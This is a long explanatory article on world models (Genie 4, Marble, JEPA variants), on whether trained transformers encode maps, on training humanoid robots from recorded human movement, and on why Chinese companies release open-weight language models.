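*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the new version on 27 October, with sound, more natural human movement and better physics. Users can change the weather or add people while the scene is running. Google calls the model experimental, and long sessions can still produce visual inconsistencies. At launch, only selected testers could use it. Genie 3 had reached a wider group in January, when Google opened an experimental version to its AI Ultra subscribers in the US (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*).

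Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has adapted Genie 3 to simulate rare road events, such as a tornado or an elephant. If something happens once in 50 million miles, a fleet that drives a million miles a week encounters it about once a year, while a simulator can produce a thousand versions in an afternoon. But rare events are also rare in the videos that models learn from, so predictions about them are likely to be the least accurate. I would trust such a simulation more to test whether the car's software detects an elephant than to predict how the car would slide after swerving around it.

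### Does generated video obey physics?

Looking right and being right can come apart even for a falling ball. A ball dropped from rest falls about 1.2 meters in half a second, but only 0.3 meters in the first quarter of a second, because it speeds up as it falls:

distance = ½ · 9.8 · t²

At 24 frames a second, the fall takes 12 frames. A generated ball that fell at constant speed would start and finish in the right places but be 30 centimeters too low halfway through the fall. A casual viewer might not notice the error, but a robot trying to catch the ball would miss.

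One way to test a model is to film a real event, give the model the opening frames, and compare the objects' positions in its video with their positions in the real footage. This works for a ball but less well for a tumbling die, where many different endings are physically correct. A fair test of the die would need many videos and a check on whether each motion was possible. Human ratings are easier to collect, but they mostly measure whether the video looks plausible, and renderers are already good at producing plausible-looking video.

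The field has no agreed test for world models. According to 科技日报, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) surveyed 102 public benchmarks for world models, robots, driving and drones. It found them fragmented, remote from practice and isolated from one another, and said some of their creators were both "referee and athlete". BAAI released its own evaluation system, with four rankings, on 24 November. Google says Genie 4 can simulate collisions and aerodynamics, but that doesn't establish how often it simulates them correctly.

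### Marble: a scene stored as an object

World Labs' product Marble avoids the problem of the red door by building the scene before anyone enters it. It accepts text, images, video or a rough spatial sketch. For viewing, it produces Gaussian splats, which are many small, soft-edged colored blobs, each with a position, size, orientation and transparency. A graphics program blends the ones in view into a picture. For physics, Marble produces a collision mesh, a surface that a physics engine uses to locate solid objects.

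Because the scene is a file, the door is in the same place after an hour. A developer can also load the file into other software, inspect it and correct it. But a stored scene does nothing by itself. Under the formal definition, Marble supplies a starting state, and a physics engine has to supply the transition function. The engine also needs the objects' weights and friction, which a mesh doesn't contain.

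Errors in the shape of a generated scene lead to errors in its physics. World Labs warns that generated geometry can look correct but have the wrong scale or surfaces that pass through each other. If a room is generated at twice its proper size, a cup that should take 0.39 seconds to fall from a 75-centimeter table takes 0.55 seconds. A robot trained in that room learns the wrong timing.

World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) presents the model that will power future versions of Marble. Atlas is a transformer that generates images by diffusion. It ties each image to a camera position and can also produce depth maps, which give the distance to every visible point. In the company's best demonstration, Atlas turned one photo of a garden into an aerial view that showed the garden accurately but invented its surroundings. Given two more photos, of a cottage and the main house, it produced a view that was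 accurate throughout.

The benchmark results are good but less decisive than the company's summary suggests. In 3D reconstruction tests that World Labs ran itself, Atlas had an average error of 2.5%, compared with 2.9% for the best rival, and another rival beat it on one of the seven data sets. At a distance of one meter, 2.5% is 2.5 centimeters, which is fine for a film set but a large error for a robot's fingers. Human raters also preferred Atlas to five video models at following a camera path, by 75% to 94%. But Atlas received the exact path, while the others received a description in words, and World Labs says better prompts might have helped them.

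The two approaches are already becoming less distinct. According to World Labs' *Research & Insights*, the company released a real-time version of Atlas for interactive exploration in November. That version sounds much like Genie.

### JEPA: predicting only what matters

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and the chairman of the startup AMI Labs, thinks generating every detail is a mistake. A model that has to produce the next frame of a street scene must predict every leaf on every tree, although nobody can predict the leaves and a driver doesn't need them. He argues that token-based generative models don't work for such continuous, noisy, high-dimensional data. A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but a model can't list every possible video frame, when a single frame at Genie 3's resolution has 921,600 pixels.

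This goes too far as a statement about generating video in general. Diffusion models handle continuous data without listing the possibilities, and Genie and Atlas produce convincing scenes. The argument about wasted effort is stronger. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, reports that V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot-planning model of the type LeCun favors, takes about 16 seconds to choose an action, while planning by generating pixels takes about four minutes under comparable conditions. Even 16 seconds is slow for a robot that has to react to an accident.

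LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It encodes both the current observation and the next one, and learns to predict the second encoding from the first:

loss = ‖F(E(oₜ), aₜ) − E(oₜ₊₁)‖²

The encoder can leave out details that make prediction hard, such as the leaves. But if E leaves out everything and turns every image into the same list of numbers, F can predict that list perfectly, and the loss is zero even though the model is useless. Researchers call this collapse. A model that predicts pixels doesn't have this problem, because the pixels in the target image are fixed.

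AMI Labs' newer models prevent collapse by adding a penalty called SIGReg:

total loss = prediction loss + λ · SIGReg

The penalty grows as the encodings of a batch of images depart from a bell-shaped cloud. Checking a cloud with hundreds of dimensions directly would be difficult, so the method projects the points onto random lines and checks whether they form a bell curve on each one. Identical encodings fail this check because they all land on the same spot. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts.

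A subtler failure remains. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) ran into it in *H-JEPA* when they used DROID, a collection of videos of real robot arms in many different rooms. The room hardly changes within a clip, so it is the easiest thing to predict. An encoder can give each room its own point, keep the points well spread out, and ignore the robot. This satisfies both parts of the loss but makes planning impossible. The team added a third term, which requires a small network to work out the robot's action from two successive encodings. The network can do this only if the encodings include the robot.

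### H-JEPA in the maze

The main idea of H-JEPA is to plan at several timescales at once. A person going to the airport decides to take a train before deciding where to put each foot. In the three-level version, one step at level 2 covers two steps at level 1, and one step at level 3 covers four:

1. The model encodes the current image and an image of the goal at all three levels.
2. Level 3 searches for a coarse plan that ends as close as possible to the goal.
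3. The first predicted state in that plan becomes the target for level 2, which makes a finer plan.
4. The first predicted state in the finer plan becomes the target for level 1, which produces the actual movements.
5. The robot carries out a few movements, and the process starts again with a new image.

The hardest test was a simulated maze with a four-legged robot called an ant. The ant's legs swing back and forth many times while its body drifts slowly down a corridor. The legs are hard to predict over a longer period, so training removes them from the higher levels, which keep the ant's position. No one had specified that position was important. The distance to the goal also became more informative at the higher levels, where it changed smoothly along the corridors. At level 1, it was nearly the same everywhere in the maze until the ant was close to the goal.

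The table shows the percentage of maze tasks completed. In the last column, the model still planned only at level 1 but measured the distance to the goal at whichever higher level worked best.

| Levels | Planning at all levels | Planning at level 1 only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 | – |
| 2 | 39.3 | 31.3 |
| 3 | 73.3 | 22.0 |
| 4 | 63.3 | 26.7 |

So a better measure of distance helps somewhat by itself. Dividing the route into stages also helps. An earlier design that did this without the more abstract levels reached a little over half the success rate of three-level H-JEPA. The jump from 18% to 73% needed both, and H-JEPA also needed less computing to plan than the single-level model.

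The maze was the most favorable case. In a simpler task with four rooms, H-JEPA and the earlier design performed about equally well. In Push-T, where the model has to push a T-shaped block into place, the three-level model did badly, probably because the recordings were short and it could use only 58% as many training examples as the single-level model. All these tests took place in simulation with a fixed camera and background. On DROID, the team compared the planned arm movements with those of a human operator but didn't run the plans on a robot.

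*WARP-JEPA* (November 2026) keeps the trained hierarchy unchanged and adds networks that learn to propose good plans, so the planner doesn't have to search from scratch. On its version of the maze tasks, this raised a three-level model's success rate from 58.7% to 80.7%. On Push-T, the best three-level result was still only 18.3%, up from 15.2%.

*Skill-JEPA* (2026) tested three single-level world models in a simulated ant maze. When planning with ordinary actions, all three could reach goals one cell away, but they succeeded at most 1% of the time at two cells. When they planned with learned "skills", which represent short sequences of movement, they succeeded 71% to 90% of the time at one cell but only 3% to 11% at four cells, which is still a short distance.

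### Do language models already contain a world model?

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues took the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They turned each route into a list of directions, such as "east, north, north", and trained transformers from scratch to predict the next direction. These were small models in the style of GPT-2, with no training on English text.

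One model learned from shortest routes, one from routes that would be shortest if street lengths were slightly different, and one from random routes. Between 96% and 99% of the routes they produced through Manhattan were valid, and the first model found the shortest route 97% of the time. The team then replaced some of the turns with random legal turns that still left a way to reach the destination. The table shows the percentage of routes that were still valid.

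| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly shortest | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

Huckins's example is accurate for the first two models, which break down after very few detours, but not for the third. This is probably because a training set of only efficient routes contains no wrong turns, while the random routes include every kind.

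Vafa and colleagues still concluded that none of the models had recovered the street map. They argue that predicting a legal next move is too easy a test. In a game where players drop disks into seven columns that each hold 1,000, a program that picks a column at random and ignores the board will nearly always make a legal move. A better test takes two routes that end at the same corner with the same destination, and checks whether the model treats the same next moves as legal after both. The random-route model passed this test only half the time, and a map reconstructed from its directions had streets at impossible angles and flyovers that don't exist.

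Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside that same model and came to a different conclusion. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the model's internal numbers with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited those numbers to move the taxi next to its destination, the model's next turn took it there. This worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, so the model was using the map. They also found a sort of compass that represents the direction of the destination. When they disabled it, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

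On this account, the model has a good map but sometimes misidentifies its current position. It packs thousands of intersections into a fairly small set of numbers, so their representations overlap. When a trip is long and the destination is still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and interference from another intersection can overwhelm it. The model then makes an illegal turn that would be legal somewhere else. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal or removed the interference, most of the illegal turns became much less likely.

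I find this convincing for the random-route model, which was already the best of the three, but it doesn't show that the shortest-route models have a good map too. It also matters less to a passenger, because the taxi is in the wrong place whether the map or the position tracking is at fault. With three-quarters of the turns replaced by the least likely legal ones, the random-route model made an illegal turn on about a quarter of its rides.

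The larger dispute is about language models trained on ordinary text. Vafa and colleagues gave several of them a puzzle about seating three people. GPT-4 solved it every time when the clues fixed the answer, but it often acted as if different statements could follow two equivalent sets of clues. GPT-4 is now very old, so this is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The team's experiments with the board game Othello may be more relevant. As with the taxis, a model trained on varied data, in this case artificial games, kept track of the board well, while one trained on championship games did not.

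Text about the physical world is closer to the championship games, because people write down what is interesting and leave out most of what everyone knows, such as how a full cup tilts when someone pushes it near the rim. Zhu Jun, who founded the Chinese video company Shengshu, told 科技日报 that language models learn mainly from associations in text and lack the understanding of weight, softness and collision that comes from physical interaction. But Zhu doesn't expect world models to replace language models and thinks general intelligence will need both.

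Genie 4 already works this way. According to Gangwar, the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks the user's request into smaller steps, monitors the scene as Genie generates it, and revises the steps if the user changes something. Google DeepMind advertises the result as worlds with "plausible cause-and-effect sequences". If a vase falls in one of these worlds and a character comes running, the world model generates the fall, but the character's reaction may well have come from the language model.

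## Can humanoid robots learn from recordings of people moving?

A robot that can predict what happens when it pushes a cup still has to learn how people pick one up. People rarely write down how they make such movements, so robot companies now pay people to do chores in front of cameras. James O'Donnell's entry on humanoid data is about this new kind of work.

Some of the data collection is strange. According to the article as published by MIT Technology Review Japan, one app offered O'Donnell cryptocurrency for videos of putting food in a bowl, microwaving it and taking it out. A website invited O'Donnell to steer a robot arm in Shenzhen through puzzles. Gig workers in Nigeria, Argentina and India film themselves doing housework in their own homes. In Chinese training centers, people wearing exoskeletons and virtual reality headsets repeat a movement such as wiping a table hundreds of times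 a day. A US delivery company has put sensors on its staff.

Humanoids are harder to train than simple robot arms, but companies think they will fit more easily into places where people work now, and may one day replace those people. Venture capitalists put $6.1 billion into humanoids in 2025. O'Donnell wasn't sure that anyone could collect enough recordings for a breakthrough, was even less sure that the result would be a profitable business, and thought 2026 might settle the matter. By December, the doubt about collecting enough recordings looked much weaker than the doubt about profit.

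### Why robots need recordings

Language models could learn from text on the internet, but the largest open collection of robots performing tasks contains only 3,500 hours of data, according to Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything*. Watching all of it at eight hours a day would take about 14 months.

Humanoid robots can learn to walk in simulation. Figure, a humanoid company, had a virtual copy of its robot try to walk millions of times while a program scored each attempt, and the resulting model also worked on the physical robot. Handling objects is harder. In 2017 researchers tried to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail. A robot that starts with random movements may never hit the nail and so never earn a reward to learn from. When the researchers added smaller rewards for steps along the way, the simulated robot learned the task in 50 hours but held the hammer awkwardly.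 With 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and hammered better.

The awkward grip probably wouldn't have worked on a real hammer, because the simulator got friction wrong. O'Donnell mentions elasticity as another weak point. The Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of practice in 94,200 varied virtual scenes, which was enough for a real robot to put an apple on a plate. Its researchers didn't attempt cloth, rope or tight insertions. But simulators are improving, and *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog, describes one that can now model cables and cloth.

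That leaves recordings of the real world, which differ in what they capture:

| Source | What it provides | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation (a person steers the robot) | Movements the robot can certainly make | Every hour takes a robot and an operator |
| Gloves, exoskeletons and handheld grippers | Precise hand movements | Special equipment, and some of it forces people to move like robots |
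| First-person video | Ordinary work in a great many places | Hand positions are often estimates, and force and touch are missing |
| Simulation | Almost unlimited practice | Friction and soft objects are hard to get right |

Video doesn't record force, which matters because a hand holding an egg looks much the same whether it grips lightly or is about to break the shell. O’Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, adds that video doesn't show the motor limits of any particular robot's wrist.

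Companies therefore mix the sources. Zhu Jun of Shengshu described the mix to Science and Technology Daily as a pyramid, with internet video at the base and a small amount of robot data at the tip. Zhu said robots need the video for their abilities to grow and the robot data for the technology to become usable.

### From a person's hand to a robot's

The basic method is imitation learning. A robot's policy, the program that chooses its actions, receives a camera image o and an instruction l, and training brings its action π(o, l) closer to the demonstrator's action a:

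loss = average of ‖a − π(o, l)‖²

This simple version is known to fail when people demonstrate the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrators reach 10 centimeters to the left of a vase and the other half 10 centimeters to the right, the action with the lowest average error is to reach straight into the vase. Newer policies avoid this by generating one plausible movement, much as an image generator produces one plausible picture.

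Policies trained by imitation also drift. Like the taxi models trained only on efficient routes, they do badly once a small mistake puts them in a situation the demonstrations didn't cover, so varied demonstrations help.

Most current policies are vision-language-action models. They start from a model that already handles pictures and text, and add a part that outputs movements. Before such a model can learn from a person, software has to convert the person's movements into the robot's. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, an Nvidia project, did this in four steps:

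1. Software estimates how the head camera moved and where 21 points on each hand were.
2. It expresses each wrist position relative to where the wrist was at the start of a short sequence. Otherwise, turning the head would look like moving the arm.
3. It searches for angles of the robot hand's 22 joints that reproduce the person's pose without bending any joint too far.
4. The model learns to predict the wrist movements and joint angles from the images and the instruction.

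The training data had to include finger movements. When the team trained on wrist movements alone, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. Training on fingertip positions worked better but inconsistently, because a small error in a fingertip's position could produce an impossible set of joint angles.

A two-finger gripper needs much less detail. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, reduce the whole hand to one number, the distance d between thumb and index finger, scaled to run from 0 (closed) to 1 (open):

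openness = (d − d_closed) / (d_open − d_closed)

If a closed hand measures 1 centimeter and an open one 11, the gripper opens halfway for a gap of 6 centimeters. That number can't represent rolling a screw between two fingers, so some of people's skill with their hands is lost before training starts.

Zheng and colleagues also needed more than human video to get their best results. After training a model on 20,854 hours of human video, they trained it on a much smaller set of people and robots doing similar tasks at matching tables, with about 50 hours of people and only four of robots. The model could then learn to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, with a success rate of 88%. Its success rate at unscrewing bottles was 55%. Models that skipped either of the two earlier training stages failed at both tasks.

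### Does performance rise with hours?

Earlier studies mostly used tens or hundreds of hours of human video. Zheng and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours and found that the error in predicting human movements fell along an almost perfect line when plotted against the logarithm of the hours:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 · ln D

The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours, with the error falling from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000. The paper defines D as hours, but that would make the squared error negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible.

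Performance on real robots rose too. The table compares this result with later ones. "Completion" and "progress" give credit for partly finished tasks, while "success" counts only finished ones.

| Experiment | Human video | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, five tasks after robot demonstrations | 1,000 to 20,000 hours | Completion rose from 30% to 71% |
| Ma and colleagues, 20 tasks without demonstrations | 45,900 hours added to 14,600 hours of robot data | Success rose from 20.0% to 30.5% |
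| Ma and colleagues, four tasks with new lighting and tablecloths, after robot demonstrations | 50,000 hours, compared with none | Success rose from 2.5% to 67.5% |
| Nvidia's GR00T 2, 72 tasks | Increasing amounts | Progress rose from 50% to 70% |

*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) kept the robot data and the number of training steps fixed while increasing the human video from none to 7,831 hours. Performance on four real-robot tasks improved with each increase, so longer training can't explain the gains. With 20 trials per task, a ten-point gap between one model and the next could easily be chance, but the steady improvement is harder to explain that way.

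The relationship looks real and fairly predictable within the range people have tested, but I would be more cautious about the gains to expect from more data. Zheng and colleagues write that they found no evidence of diminishing returns, yet a logarithmic law implies diminishing returns. Each doubling of the data added about 9.5 points of task completion on average, and a doubling takes another 1,000 hours of recording when starting from 1,000 hours but another 20,000 when starting from 20,000.

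Variety also matters. Ma and colleagues found that additional hours of recordings helped more when they covered new tasks and scenes than when they repeated the same ones. For general training, footage from a gig worker's kitchen may therefore help more than footage of another hundred wipes of one table in a training center. *HumanScale* (2026) similarly found that adding human video kept improving results on unseen tasks, while adding robot data, which covered fewer scenes and objects, stopped helping.

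These results don't show that a robot can be useful in an unfamiliar home. Even a mild change, a new tablecloth, cut the success rate of robots trained without human video almost to zero. In simulation, Ma and colleagues' model succeeded 92% of the time in clean scenes like those in its robot demonstrations, but 69% of the time in randomly varied ones. Their version trained on both human and robot data reached 85% in the varied scenes, but only 14% without any demonstrations from that simulator.

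A robot can learn a single narrow task from very little data. *HumanEgo* (2026) trained robots to do tasks such as putting a croissant on a plate or turning a table's crank, using 30 minutes of human video for each. The thousands of hours of recordings are for robots that can do many things in many places.

### What the hours cost

Suppose 1,000 people each record four hours a day for $10 an hour, and half of the footage is usable. That is roughly the share Ma and colleagues kept from about 104,000 hours of mostly internet video. The workforce produces 2,000 usable hours a day, so:

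100,000 usable hours ÷ 2,000 a day = 50 working days

200,000 recorded hours × $10 = $2 million

The same people could record as much human video as was used to train GR00T 2 (403,000 hours, according to 虎嗅网) in about 200 working days, for $8 million in wages. Cameras, labeling and computing would add to this, but $8 million is about 0.13% of what investors put into humanoids in 2025, so wages clearly don't limit the scale. O'Shei reports that Nvidia already has a million hours and released 100,000 of them in November.

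Teleoperation is far slower. If fifty robots each yielded four usable hours a day, 250 days a year, they would take 20 years to reach a million hours.

It is less clear whether human video is also cheaper for the same amount of learning. In *HumanNet* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 hours of human video matched one trained on 100 hours of robot data, but the comparison measured prediction error, not how well a robot performed. At that ratio, one hour of robot data is worth ten hours of human video, which cost $200 at $20 per usable hour. Robot data would then be the cheaper option at anything below $200 an hour, at least until more of it stopped improving the model. Internet video changes this calculation because nobody pays to record it.

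Logarithmic improvement eventually becomes expensive because each equal gain requires twice as much data. Ten more doublings from GR00T 2's level would take over 400 million hours of recordings and cost about $8 billion in wages. Companies will presumably look for better methods long before that.

### Robots at work by December 2026

GR00T 2, which Nvidia presented on 9 November, is the clearest test of the entry so far. It is a world action model, which predicts future camera images together with the robot's movements, so it can learn from video how objects respond as well as how hands move. Besides the human video, Nvidia trained it on 10,000 hours of data from handheld grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation.

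Nvidia tested it on 50 tasks that the robot had never done. With no demonstrations, the average success rate was 40%. Docca reports that the robot completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once, which is a more flattering figure. The average rose to 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five. Five demonstrations took less than three minutes of robot time.

This partly answers O'Donnell's question about how many thousands of recordings it takes to teach a robot to cook dinner. A short task may need only five new recordings, in addition to several hundred thousand hours of other people's recorded work. But cooking dinner takes many steps, and mistakes compound for robots as they do for software agents. A robot that completed each step correctly 95% of the time would finish a 30-step dinner about one time in five.

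Robots succeed more often when they can recover from mistakes. Nvidia added a reasoning model that checks progress and triggers a repair when, for example, a part falls. In tests with three kinds of toy, the robot assembled 97 or 98 out of 100 with the model, compared with 71 to 84 without it. Even 25 failures per 1,000 might be too many for a factory, depending on what each one costs.

Companies are still experimenting. Foxconn is applying GR00T 2 to server manufacturing, Nexuni is testing it on laundry, and Siemens is evaluating it for industrial uses. Google DeepMind (2026) said in July that its newest on-device robot model could adapt to a completely new body with a few hours of data, but offered it only to early-access partners. 虎嗅网 judges that GR00T 2 has not yet been proven over long periods in complex factories, and that its results come mainly from Nvidia's own experiments. Homes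 vary even more than factories, and companies that operate robots in them do so partly to collect more data.

Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said in August that the biggest bottleneck is weak generalization, according to *李飞飞、杨立昆纷纷入局，AI“下一个必争之地”会诞生人类智能吗？* (2026) in the Shanghai newspaper Wen Hui Bao (文汇报). Unitree sells humanoids, so Wang had little reason to exaggerate the problem. GR00T 2's jump from 40% to 95% with a few demonstrations fits his view. The robot was physically capable of nearly all the tasks, but the model often couldn't complete them without demonstrations.

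General-purpose language models may also compete with robot models trained on recorded movement. 虎嗅网 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a simulated test of two-armed robots, where Ma and colleagues' model trained on human video had a success rate of 14%. Anthropic ran its own test, and the setups may differ. Speed is also a problem. In another test, GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds per decision, while the small version of GR00T 2 takes about 0.12. For now, it is probably more practical to have a language model plan and a robot model control the movement, as Nvidia's toy assembly already does.

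### The people in the recordings

O'Donnell also asks what a video of someone opening a microwave is worth. At $10 an hour, a worker earns about eight cents for a 30-second clip. The fee normally doesn't depend on what robot companies later make from the recording. Workers who take cryptocurrency also risk its price falling.

Besides the wearer's hands, a head-mounted camera can record children, letters on the table and medicine on a shelf, and the worker can't consent for everyone else in the home. In New York, the startup Shift offered free apartment cleaning in May and planned to sell robotics companies the footage from cameras in its cleaners' caps. The customers knew about the trade, but a visitor who left a bank statement on the counter would not have agreed to have it filmed.

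People in online videos may not know that they are training robots. More than 80% of Ma and colleagues' 50,000 hours came from the internet. Publishing such collections lets universities and small companies do research that only large companies could otherwise afford, but it makes consent hard to withdraw, because deleting the original doesn't remove copies that others have downloaded.

Employees are in a weaker position than gig workers, who can at least decline a job. The US delivery company wants its sensor data both to study workplace injuries and to train robots that would replace the staff wearing the sensors. A worker might want to help with the first but object to the second. Separate consent for each would be easy to arrange, but it would offer little protection if refusing put the worker's job at risk.

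## Why do Chinese companies let anyone download their models?

Nvidia can afford to give away recordings for training robots because the people who use them will probably buy its chips. Chinese companies have a less obvious reason to give away whole language models, which are often the main thing they have to sell. Caiwei Chen tries to explain it in the entry on China's open-source bet.

In January 2025, DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, released its reasoning model R1. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the model's ability and efficiency shocked investors, and Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. Z.ai (which makes the GLM models), Moonshot (Kimi) and MiniMax also released strong open models, as did Alibaba, whose Qwen series is older than R1. Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to over 100 in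 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). Chen concludes that the shift to open models will not be reversed.

### What people get when they download a model

Strictly, most of these models are open-weight, not open source, because their makers publish too little about the training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with available training data made up 79% of downloads up to 2022 but only about 39% in 2025.

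A bank can run Qwen on its own computers without that information, but a researcher needs it to find out whether a model learned from censored news or from a competitor's chatbot.

What people can do with a downloaded model also depends on its license. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 under a license that restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use. A month later it released R1 under the MIT License, which permits almost anything, and Alibaba released Qwen3 under similarly permissive terms.

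### Scarce chips and other motives

Chen's entry gives three motives. Open models win over developers, outsiders contribute improvements that make up for scarce chips, and wide adoption leads to paid use of the company's API, which lets other software send text to a model on the company's servers.

The chip shortage goes back to October 2022, when the US restricted exports of the most powerful chips for training language models. Shao and Graylin (2026) argue in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China*, an opinion piece for Fortune, that these controls pushed Chinese companies into openness, not a grand strategy. The shortage explains why the companies want efficient models, but it doesn't by itself explain why they give them away, since a company can also sell an efficient model.

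The missing step is the cost of serving users. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, and running the finished model takes two. So

15 trillion training tokens × 6 = 45 trillion served tokens × 2

and a model trained on 15 trillion tokens has used as much arithmetic again once it has processed 45 trillion for its users. In one week of November 2026, DeepSeek's most popular model processed about 65 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. That figure comes from 陈 (2026), in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*, a German-language report on the portal China.org.cn. Much of that text is repeated, and reusing earlier calculations makes it cheaper to process. Even so, a company short of chips would struggle to meet such demand and train its next model at the same time. If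 the weights are public, foreign cloud companies can do the serving on their own chips.

Those cloud companies also collect the fees, so this motive conflicts with the third one in Chen's entry. When the US hosting company Fireworks runs a Chinese model, the customer pays Fireworks, and under a license like R1's the developer gets nothing. Releasing the model earns the developer money only if enough customers choose its own service or buy something else from it. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that Qwen users may bring business to Chinese cloud services, which Alibaba sells. A startup without a cloud business still gets attention, which helps it attract investors and staff.

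The argument that outside contributions improve the models is weaker. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, describes a cycle in which adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. By March 2026 Hugging Face had more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, but most adapt it to one purpose and don't improve Qwen itself. Alibaba does get bug reports, faster software and free evidence about which changes work. That saves it some experiments, but volunteers don't supply the thousands of chips needed for the next big training run.

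*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) adds two motives that have little to do with chips: national prestige and a wish to undermine US labs' revenue. Prices have come under pressure. Shao and Graylin report that OpenAI cut the price of its inexpensive GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, and that even after the cut, DeepSeek's V4 Flash, one point behind it on a general index, cost 60% less per task. But a company would cut its prices to win customers whether or not it meant to hurt a foreign competitor.

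The Chinese government mostly encouraged what companies were already doing. Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory* describes the "AI+" plan, which sets goals for the number of open models at different levels of performance. China approved the full text in July 2025, six months after R1.

### What the download study counted

For evidence that the strategy is working, Chen's entry relies on Longpre and colleagues' study, by researchers from MIT, Hugging Face and elsewhere. It gives Chinese developers 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025 and US developers 15.86%. (The paper itself has 15.8% in one place and 15.7% in another.)

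The team had access to Hugging Face's internal records, and it cleaned them carefully:

1. It left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 models accounted for 97.6% of all downloads.
2. It counted at most one download per user per day, because automatic processes often fetch the same file again and again.
3. For the yearly figures, it counted only models created within that year. Old software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses.
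4. It credited each model to the country of the organization that uploaded it.

Because of the last step, China's lead of just over one point can't establish whose models people preferred. Individual users and international online groups accounted for 57.6% of the downloads, and many of them repackage other people's models. One group that compresses models for home computers had 16.4% by itself, nearly as much as all of China. Downloads of its versions of Qwen and Meta's Llama count as international, not as Chinese or American.

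The study also includes image and speech models. DeepSeek and Qwen accounted for about 14 of China's 17.1 points, so the national figure mostly reflects two developers.

Download counts also don't measure use. A company may download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while a programmer's test script may download another every day without ever sending it a prompt. Longpre and colleagues recommend using their data for broad trends, not precise shares.

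### The figures in 2026

The trend was much clearer a year later. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models and found that Chinese models overtook US ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that by late November Chinese models had led on OpenRouter for 30 weeks in a row.

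| Measure | China | US |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues: downloads of new models of all kinds, year to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Hugging Face: downloads in the year to March 2026 | 41% | not given |
| Lambert and Brand: total downloads of language models to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million |
| Yicai Global and 陈: tokens processed by OpenRouter's top nine models, week to 22 November 2026 | 111 trillion | 19 trillion |

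Part of the jump from 17.1% to 41% may come from the different methods used in each row. Lambert and Brand's numbers also depend heavily on one family of models, Qwen, which had 942 million of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads. Many of those downloads were of small models that run on a laptop and that test software fetches repeatedly. When Lambert and Brand compared large models with others of similar size, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had about 17 to 20 times the expected downloads, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 had far fewer than expected.

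OpenRouter measures use more directly. The six Chinese models in its top nine processed more than half of that week's 210 trillion tokens, so Chinese models led regardless of where the models outside the top nine came from. But token counts don't show how many people use a model. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), agents send 79% of tokens, and an agent may reread its own work hundreds of times during a task. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's data but decided against it, partly because the figures favor models that customers can't easily get elsewhere. Large buyers of Claude or GPT can go straight to Anthropic or OpenAI.

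Chinese labs' revenue has not kept up with the use of their models. 陈 reports that in software writing, the largest category of spending on OpenRouter, Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of spending and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%. People seem willing to pay more when a mistake would be expensive. A Chinese lab can therefore win most of the traffic without earning enough to pay for its next model, which is the main financial risk of letting anyone download its models.

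### Adoption in other countries

Chen's entry also cites national programs in Singapore and Malaysia that build on Chinese models. AI Singapore, for example, based a version of SEA-LION, its model for Southeast Asian languages, on Qwen. A small country gets a strong general model for free and pays only for additional training in its own languages. It can also keep the data on computers within its borders, under its own laws.

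Richer countries may prefer to build their own models. South Korea chose five companies, including LG and Naver, to develop competitive domestic models. Hugging Face reports that three Korean models were trending on its platform at once in February 2026.

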